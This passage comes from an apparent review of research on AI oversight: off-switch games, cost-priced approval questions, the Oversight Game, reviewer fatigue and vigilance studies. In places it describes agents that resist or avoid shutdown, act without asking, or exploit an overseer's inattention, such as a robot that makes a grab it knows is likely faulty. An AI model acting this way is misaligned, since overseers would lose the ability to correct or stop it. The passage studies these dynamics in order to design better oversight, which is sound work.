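Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in being overruled. For this agent, the human's power to override it is only a risk to the goal, so it has a reason to make overrides less likely, whatever the goal is. The reason disappears if the agent is uncertain about its goal, but only if its uncertainty is calibrated and the human is rational. Clark acknowledges that researchers disagree about how common settled agents are. Under the threshold, a settled agent would not ask for human input at any positive price, because it assigns zero value to asking.

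### Repairs that use up attention

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results of the off-switch game hold only if feedback is free. Freedman and Gleave relax, in turn, the assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that feedback costs nothing, and they look for ways to repair the results.

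In a longer game, the robot has a reason to stay on when told to shut down. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down. It would comply in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to pause and propose the other action in the next round. Letting the human reply "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. A rational human then says "shut down" only if nothing the robot might still propose is worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to stay on.

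The human is also more likely to make mistakes in a longer game, because the robot may propose a plan with many steps and branches, which is harder to judge than a single action. The more mistakes the robot expects from the human, the more willing it is to ignore an instruction to shut down. To fix this, Freedman and Gleave suggest that the human approve only plans in which the robot checks with the human before each small step, since people can judge small steps fairly well.

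That repair requires a question at every step, so it works only if questions don't burden the human. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a sofa cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner didn't want, but would be so annoying as to be practically useless. Once the burden of answering is counted, the best robot rejects plans like this and sometimes acts without asking.

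The size of the steps also affects whether the threshold is met. Suppose a job has an expected harm of 1, spread evenly over 40 steps, and a question costs 0.05. Each step has an expected harm of 0.025, so no single step justifies a question. But a person who reviewed the whole plan and removed the harmful steps would prevent an expected harm of 1, which is twenty times the cost of a question. Reviewing forty steps takes longer than reviewing one, but the review is worthwhile as long as it costs less than twenty questions. An agent that applies the rule to one command at a time can therefore finish a risky job without ever asking.

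Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, so a robot that acts without asking but shuts down when told to could count as partly corrigible. They also think corrigibility may fail gracefully, because the robots in their examples that break the strict definition mostly pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to go ahead with an action that the human has just rejected. This is reassuring about the longer game, where the robot's fault is that it pauses instead of shutting down, but less so about priced feedback. A robot that skips a question hasn't been told no, so it has no reason to pause, and the human may learn of the action only from its results.

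### Charging the robot for messages

Benavoli and colleagues put a price on communication directly into the robot's payoffs. In their version of the game, the human begins by sending the robot a list of preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes is better. The robot estimates the human's utility from the list and then decides whether to try a new recipe, stick with the old one or let the human choose. If the list has length ℓ and each unit of communication costs γ, the payoffs are:

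- Act: the value of the new option, minus γℓ.
- Do nothing: the value of the old option, minus γℓ.
- Defer: the value of whichever option the human picks, minus γ(ℓ + 1).

The cost of the list is the same in all three, so it cancels out. Only the extra γ for deferring affects the choice, which gives the threshold rule again. Comparisons between recipes give no absolute scale for utility, so Benavoli and colleagues set the price in proportion to the value of the old option. This is mathematically consistent but an odd model of attention, because a ten-minute check takes ten minutes whatever the old recipe is worth.

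They prove that with a communication cost, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. Without the cost, the robot would be indifferent to whether it deferred. They describe this robot as disabling its off switch because they count any failure to defer as disabling it. But a real system can fail to defer and still leave its off switch working. A coding agent, for example, can run a command without asking for approval and leave the interrupt key working. The communication cost gives the agent a reason not to ask, but it would have a reason to disable the key only if it also expected the programmer to press the key wrongly, or if the press itself made it lose something.

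Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who values the off switch should not penalise messages to the robot. This is sound advice about penalties that designers choose. If developers lower an agent's score each time it interrupts a user, they may train it to stay quiet when it should speak up. But the human spends time answering questions whether or not the robot's payoffs include that attention cost. Suppose the robot's belief about an action's value to the human has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If its payoffs omit the attention cost, it will ask a question that prevents 0.0085 of expected harm but takes attention worth 0.05. The argument for deferring assumes that the robot maximises the human's own utility, which it fails to do when it ignores the human's time.

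There is still a case for setting the price too low on purpose. A needless question wastes at most c, whereas omitting a necessary one can lose 500, so a designer who is unsure about the robot's calibration might reasonably accept many needless questions. This works only if those questions do no other damage. If they wear down the human's attention, as they do in the model in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they also make later answers worse, and a low price is no longer the cautious choice.

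Designers can also let the agent know the price without letting it determine whether the agent defers. In Nayebi's agent with five ranked utilities, a price that counts as part of task performance can't make the agent skip waiting for approval, as long as the price stays within the fixed maximum that Nayebi sets for that part. Each deferral would still use the human's attention.

### How much a question can convey

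A question's usefulness also depends on what the human learns from it. An approval prompt has room for a command and perhaps a sentence of explanation, but the agent usually knows much more. Garber and colleagues study what happens when each side knows something the other doesn't.

In their file-deletion game, a person wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has some code that works on just one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. Not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

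| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, she learns nothing about the code from its waiting. She refuses on version 1.0, where she expects an average of −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where she expects an average of 2. The overall average is 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any code it asks about is modern, so she can agree on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, which is the best they can do without messages. So an AI that shares her goals sometimes acts without asking her, even when she is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty, and she is better off as a result.

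If questions were still free and the AI could also tell her which kind of code it has, it could always wait, and the average would be 2. But when the code is legacy, her decision adds only 0.5 on average. At any price above 0.5, the AI should go back to running legacy code without asking, however clearly it could explain the situation.

Enlarging the set of possible messages never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues prove that it can make the AI defer less. They construct games in which adding one possible message changes the AI's best behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. The extra message lets the AI and the human coordinate in new ways, and the best of these may leave more decisions to the AI. Always deferring is guaranteed to be among the best policies only when the AI can convey everything it has observed. Giving the human more information can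 also make the AI defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always waits if the person knows only the first digit of her version number, but it runs one kind of code without asking if she knows the whole number, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

These results show that a more detailed prompt can make an agent less deferential, though Garber and colleagues leave open how often such games arise in practice. The human's payoff goes up in these examples even as the agent defers less. But Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in a model may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it is still a worry.

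A different line of theory asks how much communication two parties need before they agree on what matters. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, considers N agents, some human and some AI, with M objectives. For each objective, they have to bring their estimates of its value to within ε of each other, with high probability. Nayebi proves that for some problems, any method needs at least on the order of

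M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits of communication.

The proof gives each agent a private number, and each objective depends on the sum of these numbers. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, the chance that their estimates are within ε of each other is at most 2ε · 2ᵗ. To agree to within 0.01 with 95% probability, they therefore need at least 5.6 bits for each objective. This requirement applies to every pair of agents and every objective, which is why N² and M appear in the bound.

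A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so in these problems a human who can only approve or refuse has to answer at least six times per objective. If the human says yes 93% of the time, an answer carries at most 0.37 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 15 answers. Having many separate things to agree on uses up the human's attention, while greater precision adds few answers because ε appears only inside a logarithm.

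Nayebi's upper bound is much higher. For two agents and one task, the method in the proof may need a number of messages proportional to the number of possible states of the task, and a task described by thirty yes-or-no facts has over a billion states. The lower bound applies to problems built to be hard and the upper bound to a general-purpose method, so we can't use either to estimate how many questions an ordinary programming job needs. But even the upper bound assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, and Nayebi adds that querying a human usually takes much longer than querying an AI. Nayebi therefore recommends a small set of values for AI systems, and the five ranked utilities are an attempt at one.

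### What silence shows

So far the price has applied to the robot's questions. Objecting also has a cost, k, because the human has to stop what they are doing, work out what is wrong and tell the agent what to do instead. A rational human objects only if they expect the harm to exceed k, so their silence shows only that they expected the harm to be smaller than k.

Suppose that intervening takes two minutes and that an action has a 1% chance of causing 150 minutes of repair work. The expected loss is 1.5 minutes, so the human does not intervene. They would be right not to intervene in a hundred such actions, even though the total expected loss is two and a half hours. An agent that took their silence as approval of each action would be mistaken.

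A human who objects only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of objecting, k, fails Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition, which makes no allowance for that cost. Their proof still gives a weaker guarantee. When the human stays silent, continuing is worse than shutdown by at most k in expectation. When the human objects, they get the value of shutdown minus k. Averaging over both cases, the human ends up with at least −k, instead of at least 0. This loss is modest for one decision but may be large over two hundred. The guarantee also assumes that the human has taken in the information in front of them.

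If the human may not be reading, silence is even weaker evidence that an action is harmless. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% probability that a certain kind of action is seriously harmful, and an 80% probability that the overseer isn't reading the prompts at all. An overseer who does read them would always object to serious harm. After one silence, the probability of harm falls from 10% to about 8%. After twenty silences it is still about 8%, because someone who isn't reading stays silent every time. An agent that wrongly assumed a separate 20% chance that the overseer was reading each prompt would put the probability at about 0.1% after twenty silences. In the calibration example, a smaller error was enough to stop the robot from asking.

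An explicit yes may be no better, since one keypress is often the quickest way to dismiss a prompt. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. In the survey, 31.8% said they pay less attention once an agent has performed reliably several times. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the perceived stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, much as someone weighing expected harm against k would. They could also stay busy with an AI without thinking about what it produced, so the amount of interaction is not evidence of good oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who settle for good-enough supervision, and treats this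 as a necessary adaptation to systems too fast and complex to follow in full.

Economists call this kind of behaviour rational inattention. In their models of it, which originated with Christopher Sims, people choose how much to learn, and learning more takes more attention. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) applies the idea to people who receive advice from an AI, and shows that the advice can make their decisions worse.

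A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose one action in ten is harmful and does 30 units of damage. Checking an action takes effort equivalent to 2 units of damage and always reveals whether the action is harmful. Without help, the expected damage from an unchecked action is 3 units, so a rational person checks every action and no harm gets through. Now add an AI that flags 60% of the harmful actions and none of the safe ones. An unflagged action has about a 4% chance of being harmful, so its expected damage is about 1.3 units, which is less than the effort of checking it. The person therefore stops checking unflagged actions, and out of every hundred actions, four harmful ones get through.

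This person is better off, because they avoid a checking cost of 2 per action and suffer an average harm of 1.2 instead. But the decisions are worse, and the result looks much less attractive if the harm falls on someone else, such as the colleague whose branches disappear. An agent's assurance that a command is safe could have the same effect as the missing flag.

The human's reluctance to look also gives the agent a reason not to ask. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) sets separate prices for asking and for overseeing, and gives the example of a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault. The grab is worth 430 to the operator if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is faulty, so its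 expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and they would let it go ahead even if asked. Asking costs 100, and the robot expects its question to change nothing, so it makes the grab without asking, knowing that the stack will probably fall.

In this example overseeing is free, and the operator would still step in only if they thought the chance of a fault was at least 34%. If overseeing cost 100, that threshold would rise to 42%.

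The trouble is that the operator doesn't treat the question as evidence. If the robot asked only when it knew of a fault, and the operator knew this, the question alone would make them stop the grab. Tong therefore recommends making questions scarce, so that each one carries information. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to leave messages unpriced. A busy operator has little reason to look when the robot asks about everything, because the questions carry no information, but has good reason to look every time if the robot asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost of looking.

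This works only if the robot judges the danger correctly. Tong's robot does, because in the model it directly observes whether the bracket is faulty. An overconfident robot would also ask rarely, and its operator might reasonably take its silence to mean the shelf was safe. Tong shows that an operator who ignores the robot's questions can still learn from what happens afterwards. In the warehouse, the operator would have to wait for a stack to fall or an item to drop, which happens in 90% of grabs when the bracket is faulty.

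## Models of when an agent should ask

If every question places the same burden on a person, an agent should ask whenever the benefit of the answer outweighs that burden. To apply this rule, the agent needs to know how often its own judgement and the person's answers are right. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, do the calculation for a robot arm that has just dropped an object or failed to find it. The robot can act on its own diagnosis of the failure or first ask a person one question.

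They measure costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 because the robot has to undo it and start again, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. After an unhelpful answer, the robot falls back on its own diagnosis. If that diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are:

- Act: p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 10p.
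- Ask: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

Asking and acting have the same expected cost when p, the probability that the robot is right, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because asking has an expected cost of 5.4 and acting has one of 7.0. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act. If a question costs 6, the threshold drops to 0.24, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

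The threshold also depends on the person's state. Suppose they are tired and give a correct answer only 50% of the time and an unhelpful one 45% of the time. The expected loss from asking is then 9 − 4.5p, and the threshold falls to 0.36. The robot that is right 40% of the time should now act alone, even though its judgement has not improved.

Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. How often the models asked did not track a fourfold change in the penalty for asking, and their stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type checked, moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list cut its use from 78–100% to 6% or less. The "person" the models could ask was a script that was right 80% of the time. One answer from it raised accuracy to 70–81%,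 from a level no better than always guessing the most common cause. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should base the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated penalties, not on the model's confidence.

The robot can sometimes find the answer without help. A classifier could identify the cause of an object's slip 99% of the time from the arm's force sensors, but at most 55% from camera images. Four of the six language models beat the guessing baseline for the first time when they received the force readings as ten lines of text. An agent that first checks its own sensors, or a branch's history if it is a coding agent, saves the overseer a question.

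### When to stop asking

Some robots ask a whole series of questions to learn what a person likes. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, study a robot that shows someone several possible movements and asks which is best. They score each question Q by how much the answer is expected to reveal, minus what the question costs:

I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q),

where ω stands for the person's preferences, q for their answer, and I for the expected information gain. The robot asks the question with the highest score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot choosing questions in this way should stop if and only if even the best score is negative.

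The information gain is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when giving it, so the rule favours questions that people find easy. Asking whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second splits the range of speeds in half, but hardly anyone could tell the two apart. If the robot thinks both answers are equally likely, a question yields 1 bit when the person is sure of their answer, but only 0.19 bits when they would pick the answer that fits their preferences 75% of the time. A robot that asks only when it expects to gain more than 0.3 bits would ask the first kind of question but not the second.

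A rule that tells an agent to ask only when it expects to gain enough information ignores how much is at stake. When a robot is 99% sure that an action is harmless, even a perfect answer yields only about 0.08 bits on average. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the robot won't ask, whether the remaining 1% is the chance of a scratched plate or a deleted database. The rule therefore works better for learning someone's tastes than for preventing rare disasters.

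Bıyık and colleagues allow the penalty for asking to vary with the question, and suggest that it could reflect how many similar questions the person has already seen. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use a penalty that is highest just after a question and then falls linearly to a minimum. Their kitchen robot infers which dish a person is making and can ask, for example, whether they want red or white sauce. It asks when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum possible for the dishes it is considering, exceeds the current penalty.

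This leaves gaps between questions, but the burden of earlier questions does not accumulate. If the gaps are long enough, the fiftieth question of an afternoon takes no more attention than the first.

### The Oversight Game

The rules so far let the agent decide when to use the person's attention. In practice, the person also decides when to pay attention. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model both decisions together. A trained agent, which the designers leave unchanged, proposes an action at each step. A control layer around it then chooses to play (act alone) or ask, while the human chooses to trust or oversee:

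| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can keep it, replace it or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, oversight works only if the agent asks and the human oversees at the same step. The human cannot override an agent that acts without asking, which represents settings where forcing an intervention is impractical. If the agent asks and the human trusts it, the result is like an approval prompt that someone dismisses without reading. The agent and the human also choose simultaneously, so the human has to decide whether to look before knowing whether the agent will ask. With an approval prompt, the human already knows the agent has asked.

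In the main version of the game, both players receive the same reward:

R = −λ · [unsafe action] − c_ask · [agent asks] − c_over · [human oversees].

Each bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Designers don't need to know the agent's original goal, but they must list the unsafe actions for every situation and set the penalty λ and the two costs.

Theorem 1 covers a broader class of games in which the players' rewards can differ. Each player's value splits into a part that both share and a separate part that the player's own choices can't affect. Under the ask-burden assumption, which the theorem also needs, the human's separate part does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. If the agent then loses nothing by switching in some situation, the human loses nothing either. The switch doesn't change the agent's separate part, so the shared part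 can't have fallen, and the human's separate part hasn't fallen by assumption.

If the players share a reward, the theorem is trivial because they always have the same value. Otherwise, the theorem depends heavily on the ask-burden assumption, which rules out cases where the human benefits from questions in a way that the shared part leaves out, such as by keeping up with what the agent is doing.

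Overman and Bayati also prove a weaker result without the assumption. If each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches, where γ is the weight of the next step relative to the current one. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the limit is 40, which is a weak guarantee.

Theorem 2 uses the shared reward and assumes that at least one pair of policies never carries out an unsafe action. In the safe pair with the lowest total cost of asking and overseeing, neither player can lower that cost by changing only its own policy without making the system unsafe. But if a real overseer misses even 1% of the dangerous actions put to them, there may be no safe pair, in which case the theorem does not apply.

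The theorem also doesn't imply that the players will find the safe pair. If the human always trusts, asking lowers the agent's payoff by c_ask and prevents nothing, so the agent does better to play. If the agent always plays, the human gains nothing by overseeing. Neither gains by changing policy alone, however dangerous the action is, so this pair of policies is also stable. Overman and Bayati rely on a result that independent learners in such games converge to a stable pair, but that could be this one. An overseer who has stopped reading could push a learning agent towards always playing.

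Theorem 3 bounds the loss on the original task. If no correction loses more than ε compared with letting the agent continue as trained, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the bound is 10, the same as the agent's reward for reaching the goal in Overman and Bayati's first experiment.

In that experiment, an agent learned to cross a 10-by-12 grid along dirt paths. Overman and Bayati then put lava in three places on its route without retraining it. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so each correction was a random safe move. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. As the agent and the simulated human learned, violations fell from about 15% to zero and the rate of intervention from about 50% to 28.2%. With these penalties, a check is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of stepping into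 lava by at least 0.4 percentage points, so the experiment set a very low penalty for using human attention.

The second experiment used 144 tasks adapted from ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which an AI assistant works with tools such as email and payment services. In one task, a user hosting a party tells the assistant to give door access to everyone they invited by email. Most steps are routine, but two are risky: deciding who was invited, and deciding when access should end, which the user forgot to mention. Acting without oversight has an 80% chance of incurring a penalty of 40 at the first risky step and a 75% chance at the second. Asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 3. Overman and Bayati put the expected reward at about 21 for checking only the two risky steps, −18 for checking everything and −32 for checking nothing.

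After training, the agent asked and the "human" oversaw at more than 99% of risky steps. At safe steps, the agent asked 3.9% of the time and the "human" oversaw 2.7% of the time. The "human" was a language model with the same base model as the agent but trained separately, and its prompt told it to oversee risky or ambiguous steps. The costs stayed at 3 no matter how many questions the agent had already asked, and overseeing a risky step always made it safe. The risks were also easy to tell apart, since a check at either of the party steps costs 6 and averts an expected penalty of at least 30. The experiment shows that two learning programs can coordinate without communicating. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

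### Reviewers who tire

Emre Turan simulates a reviewer who gets worse with use in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The chance that this reviewer catches a harmful action at review number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further one, and levels off at 20% after 65. A guard program scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk. It refers those above a threshold to the reviewer and allows the rest. Turan varied the threshold to find the share of referrals that let the least danger through:

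| Capacity | Safest share to refer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures don't include the value of the reviewer's time, so the difference is due to fatigue alone. With a capacity of 25, the last 60 of the 125 actions would go to a reviewer who catches one in five.

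The formula also gives a rough estimate of how many catches each extra referral loses. One more referral moves every later review back one place, which lowers the catch rate by 0.02 for each review on the sloping part of the curve. If ten harmful actions are still to come on that part, the extra referral loses about 0.2 catches. If the reviewer currently catches 80% of harmful actions, the referral also adds 0.8p catches, where p is the chance that the extra action is harmful. The referral therefore improves safety only if p is above 25%. The loss comes entirely from the decline in the catch rate. If a reviewer caught only 20% of harmful actions but never got worse, referring everything would still be safest.

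Turan says that the result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, which nobody fitted to data from people. The exact percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous, whereas nearly everything a coding agent ordinarily does is harmless. Three language models simulating cautious, pragmatic and strict reviewers agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. In the formula, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but the testers in Anthropic's study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. For these reasons, we shouldn't use 64% or 72% as a setting for a real guard.

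The idea of a tiring expert comes from research on learning to defer, in which a program learns to send each case to either an AI classifier or a human, whichever is more likely to be right. Most of this research treats the human's accuracy as constant. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) introduce FALCON, a method that counts the cases the human has handled and learns by trial and error when to use the human, within a limit on the human's share of the work.

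Their simulated human warms up before tiring. In a 100-case session with one of their example settings, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks near 100% after five cases, falls to 85% by about the thirty-eighth and approaches 70% at the end. A program using this curve could benefit from sending the human a few easy cases first, but a warm-up has no benefit under Turan's formula.

Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four methods that assume constant human accuracy at sorting images into 100 categories. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between human and AI. FALCON beat the best of the other methods by 0.8 percentage points when the human stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. Modeling fatigue therefore helps most when fatigue is severe, at least if the program is trained on the right kind of fatigue curve. FALCON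 also kept most of its lead on curves it wasn't specifically trained on.

To check FALCON against real behaviour, Zhang and colleagues used a curve from a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cases correctly recalled fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON again did best. However, the human was still simulated, following that curve while sorting images of colon tissue. They acknowledge this, and also that they treat every case as equally tiring. Their simulated human labels each image and, when tired, picks a wrong label at random, whereas someone who approves commands out of habit makes mistakes only on the harmful ones.

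### Fixed limits on the number of cases

Another approach is to cap how many cases each reviewer sees. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, observe that if one expert is best at everything, assigning each case separately would send them all to that expert. Their method, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each expert is to be right about each case, then assigns a whole batch at once to minimize serious mistakes while keeping everyone within their limit.

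A test of DeCCaF used applications for bank accounts, about 1% of them fraudulent, with a classifier and teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. An analyst's chance of error depended on the application but not on how many they had already seen. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives.

A cap is a very simple fatigue curve in which the reviewer's accuracy stays constant up to the limit, and then the reviewer stops. Below the limit, a question takes nothing away from other cases. At the limit, it displaces another case, and whatever the reviewer could have achieved on that case is lost. If a programmer can review 20 of 100 commands properly, the agent should send the 20 where review helps most. Alves and colleagues can find the equivalent of those 20 because they can see the whole batch at once. A coding agent has to decide about the fifth command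 before it knows what the sixtieth will be, so it has to save some of the programmer's attention for later commands.

### How the best policy depends on the curve

The shape of the fatigue curve can reverse the advice. Suppose an agent takes 100 routine actions, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, and then 10 risky ones, each with a 50% chance. On average, six actions are harmful. The agent can refer all 110 to a reviewer or only the 10 risky ones. Take Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, and for comparison a curve like the radiologists', falling steadily from 78% to 66% over 100 reviews and then staying level. The expected number of harmful actions that the reviewer stops is:

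| | Refer all 110 | Refer only the 10 risky ones |
|---|---|---|
| Turan's curve | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Radiologists' curve | 4.0 | 3.9 |

On Turan's curve, referring everything is a serious mistake, because the reviewer is worn out by the time the risky actions arrive. On the radiologists' curve, referring everything is slightly safer, but the hundred extra reviews stop only about 0.15 more harmful actions, so giving even a small weight to the reviewer's time would make it the worse choice.

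Once we know the curve r(ℓ), we can use a model to identify the better policy, but we can't get the curve from simulation. Turan proposes fitting it to real reviewers of agent actions. Such a study would also need to measure recovery. The reviewer in Turan's model never recovers and the one in FALCON recovers only between sessions, so we can't use either model to work out whether a ten-minute break would prevent more harm than a stricter limit on questions.

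## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

Psychologists have studied why people miss rare events since the 1940s, and their experiments point to three causes. People detect less the longer they watch, they are too quick to report nothing when there is usually nothing to find, and they stop acting on a signal that has often been wrong. A reviewer who answers approval prompts all afternoon faces all three, and a break should mainly help with the first.

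### Time on task

In 1943 the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines, and Norman Mackworth designed a laboratory test to find out. Military personnel watched a hand move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). According to a short history by Noyes, shorter watches, breaks and feedback improved performance, and amphetamines did so for a while.

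Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. It differs from Carey and Everitt's vigilance condition, which is an assumption about people rather than a finding. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that the decrement appears within five minutes in some demanding tasks.

Several explanations for the decline make different predictions. If watching uses up a limited mental resource, harder tasks should produce a steeper decline, and several experiments have found that they do. If people drift off because the task is dull, easier tasks should produce the steeper decline. Some evidence supports this too, and people report more wandering thoughts as a session goes on. One experiment found a decline when the mental load was low or high but none in between, though this result doesn't always replicate.

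A compromise theory holds that people keep the same resources but lose control over where they direct them. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) supports this theory, but Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation between the declines in vigilance and executive control as small. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still treat the cause of the vigilance decrement as an open problem after more than 75 years of research.

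Another possibility is that observers see the signals as well as before but become less willing to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two things. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone can tell a target from a harmless event. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence they want before they say yes. If H is the catch rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

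where z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has an area p to its left. A person who discriminates less well has a lower d′. A person who has only grown reluctant to say yes has the same d′ and a higher c, so they catch fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms.

Hemmerich and colleagues describe a study that linked the vigilance decrement to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. This suggests that much of the decline is a change in how people respond, which may be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

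Researchers have also studied airport screeners outside the laboratory. European rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study at one airport in which 22 screeners worked for up to an hour per session and 19 others kept to the usual limit. Both groups caught about 86% of the test threats the system inserted. In the longer sessions, the catch rate fell with time only when screeners inspected many images per minute. An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, summarised by Buser and colleagues, found a similar pattern. Above 5.4 images a minute, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

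Screeners in the hour-long sessions also worked faster and sent fewer bags for manual search as time passed, whatever the load. They could stop when they felt tired, which may have hidden some of the decline. But Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no fall in professional screeners' performance over a simulated hour either, with or without breaks.

A plausible reason for the difference is that screeners control their own pace. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) draw this distinction in *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers*. In a classic vigilance task, the scene changes whether or not the observer is ready, while an X-ray image stays on screen while the screener inspects it. Watching an agent work and interrupting it when necessary is more like Mackworth's clock, and answering approval prompts is more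 like screening bags. The vigilance decrement is therefore a stronger argument against relying on people to watch agents than against asking them to approve actions one at a time, provided the approver isn't rushed.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

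Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suspected that people often saw the rare target but pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), they had 20 young adults search for a tool among as many as 18 objects, over 1,400 trials. Half of the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed without the extra key | Missed with the extra key |
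|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Participants used the key almost entirely to correct misses. Without it, they had answered about a quarter of a second faster just before a miss than just before a catch, so a large part of the effect in this task was a motor habit. The equivalent for an approval prompt would be a short pause between the keypress and the command's execution, during which the programmer could withdraw the approval.

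But a pause can't help with something the person never looked at. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per picture when targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff also doubted that hasty keypresses explain the errors of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

Without the extra key, when half the pictures had a tool, participants caught 90% of tools and raised false alarms on 0.70% of the other pictures (d′ ≈ 3.7, c ≈ 0.6). When 2% had one, they caught 69% and raised false alarms on 0.06% (d′ ≈ 3.7, c ≈ 1.4). Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, but the criterion (c) rose, meaning participants were much less inclined to say yes. These figures are rough because they come from group averages and the low-rate condition had only about six false alarms. The formula also can't be used to distinguish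 a person who wants more evidence from one who presses "no" by reflex.

Some of this shift is reasonable. If b is the base rate, someone who wants to minimise the total cost of their errors should say yes when the evidence favours a target by a factor of more than

((1 − b)/b) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

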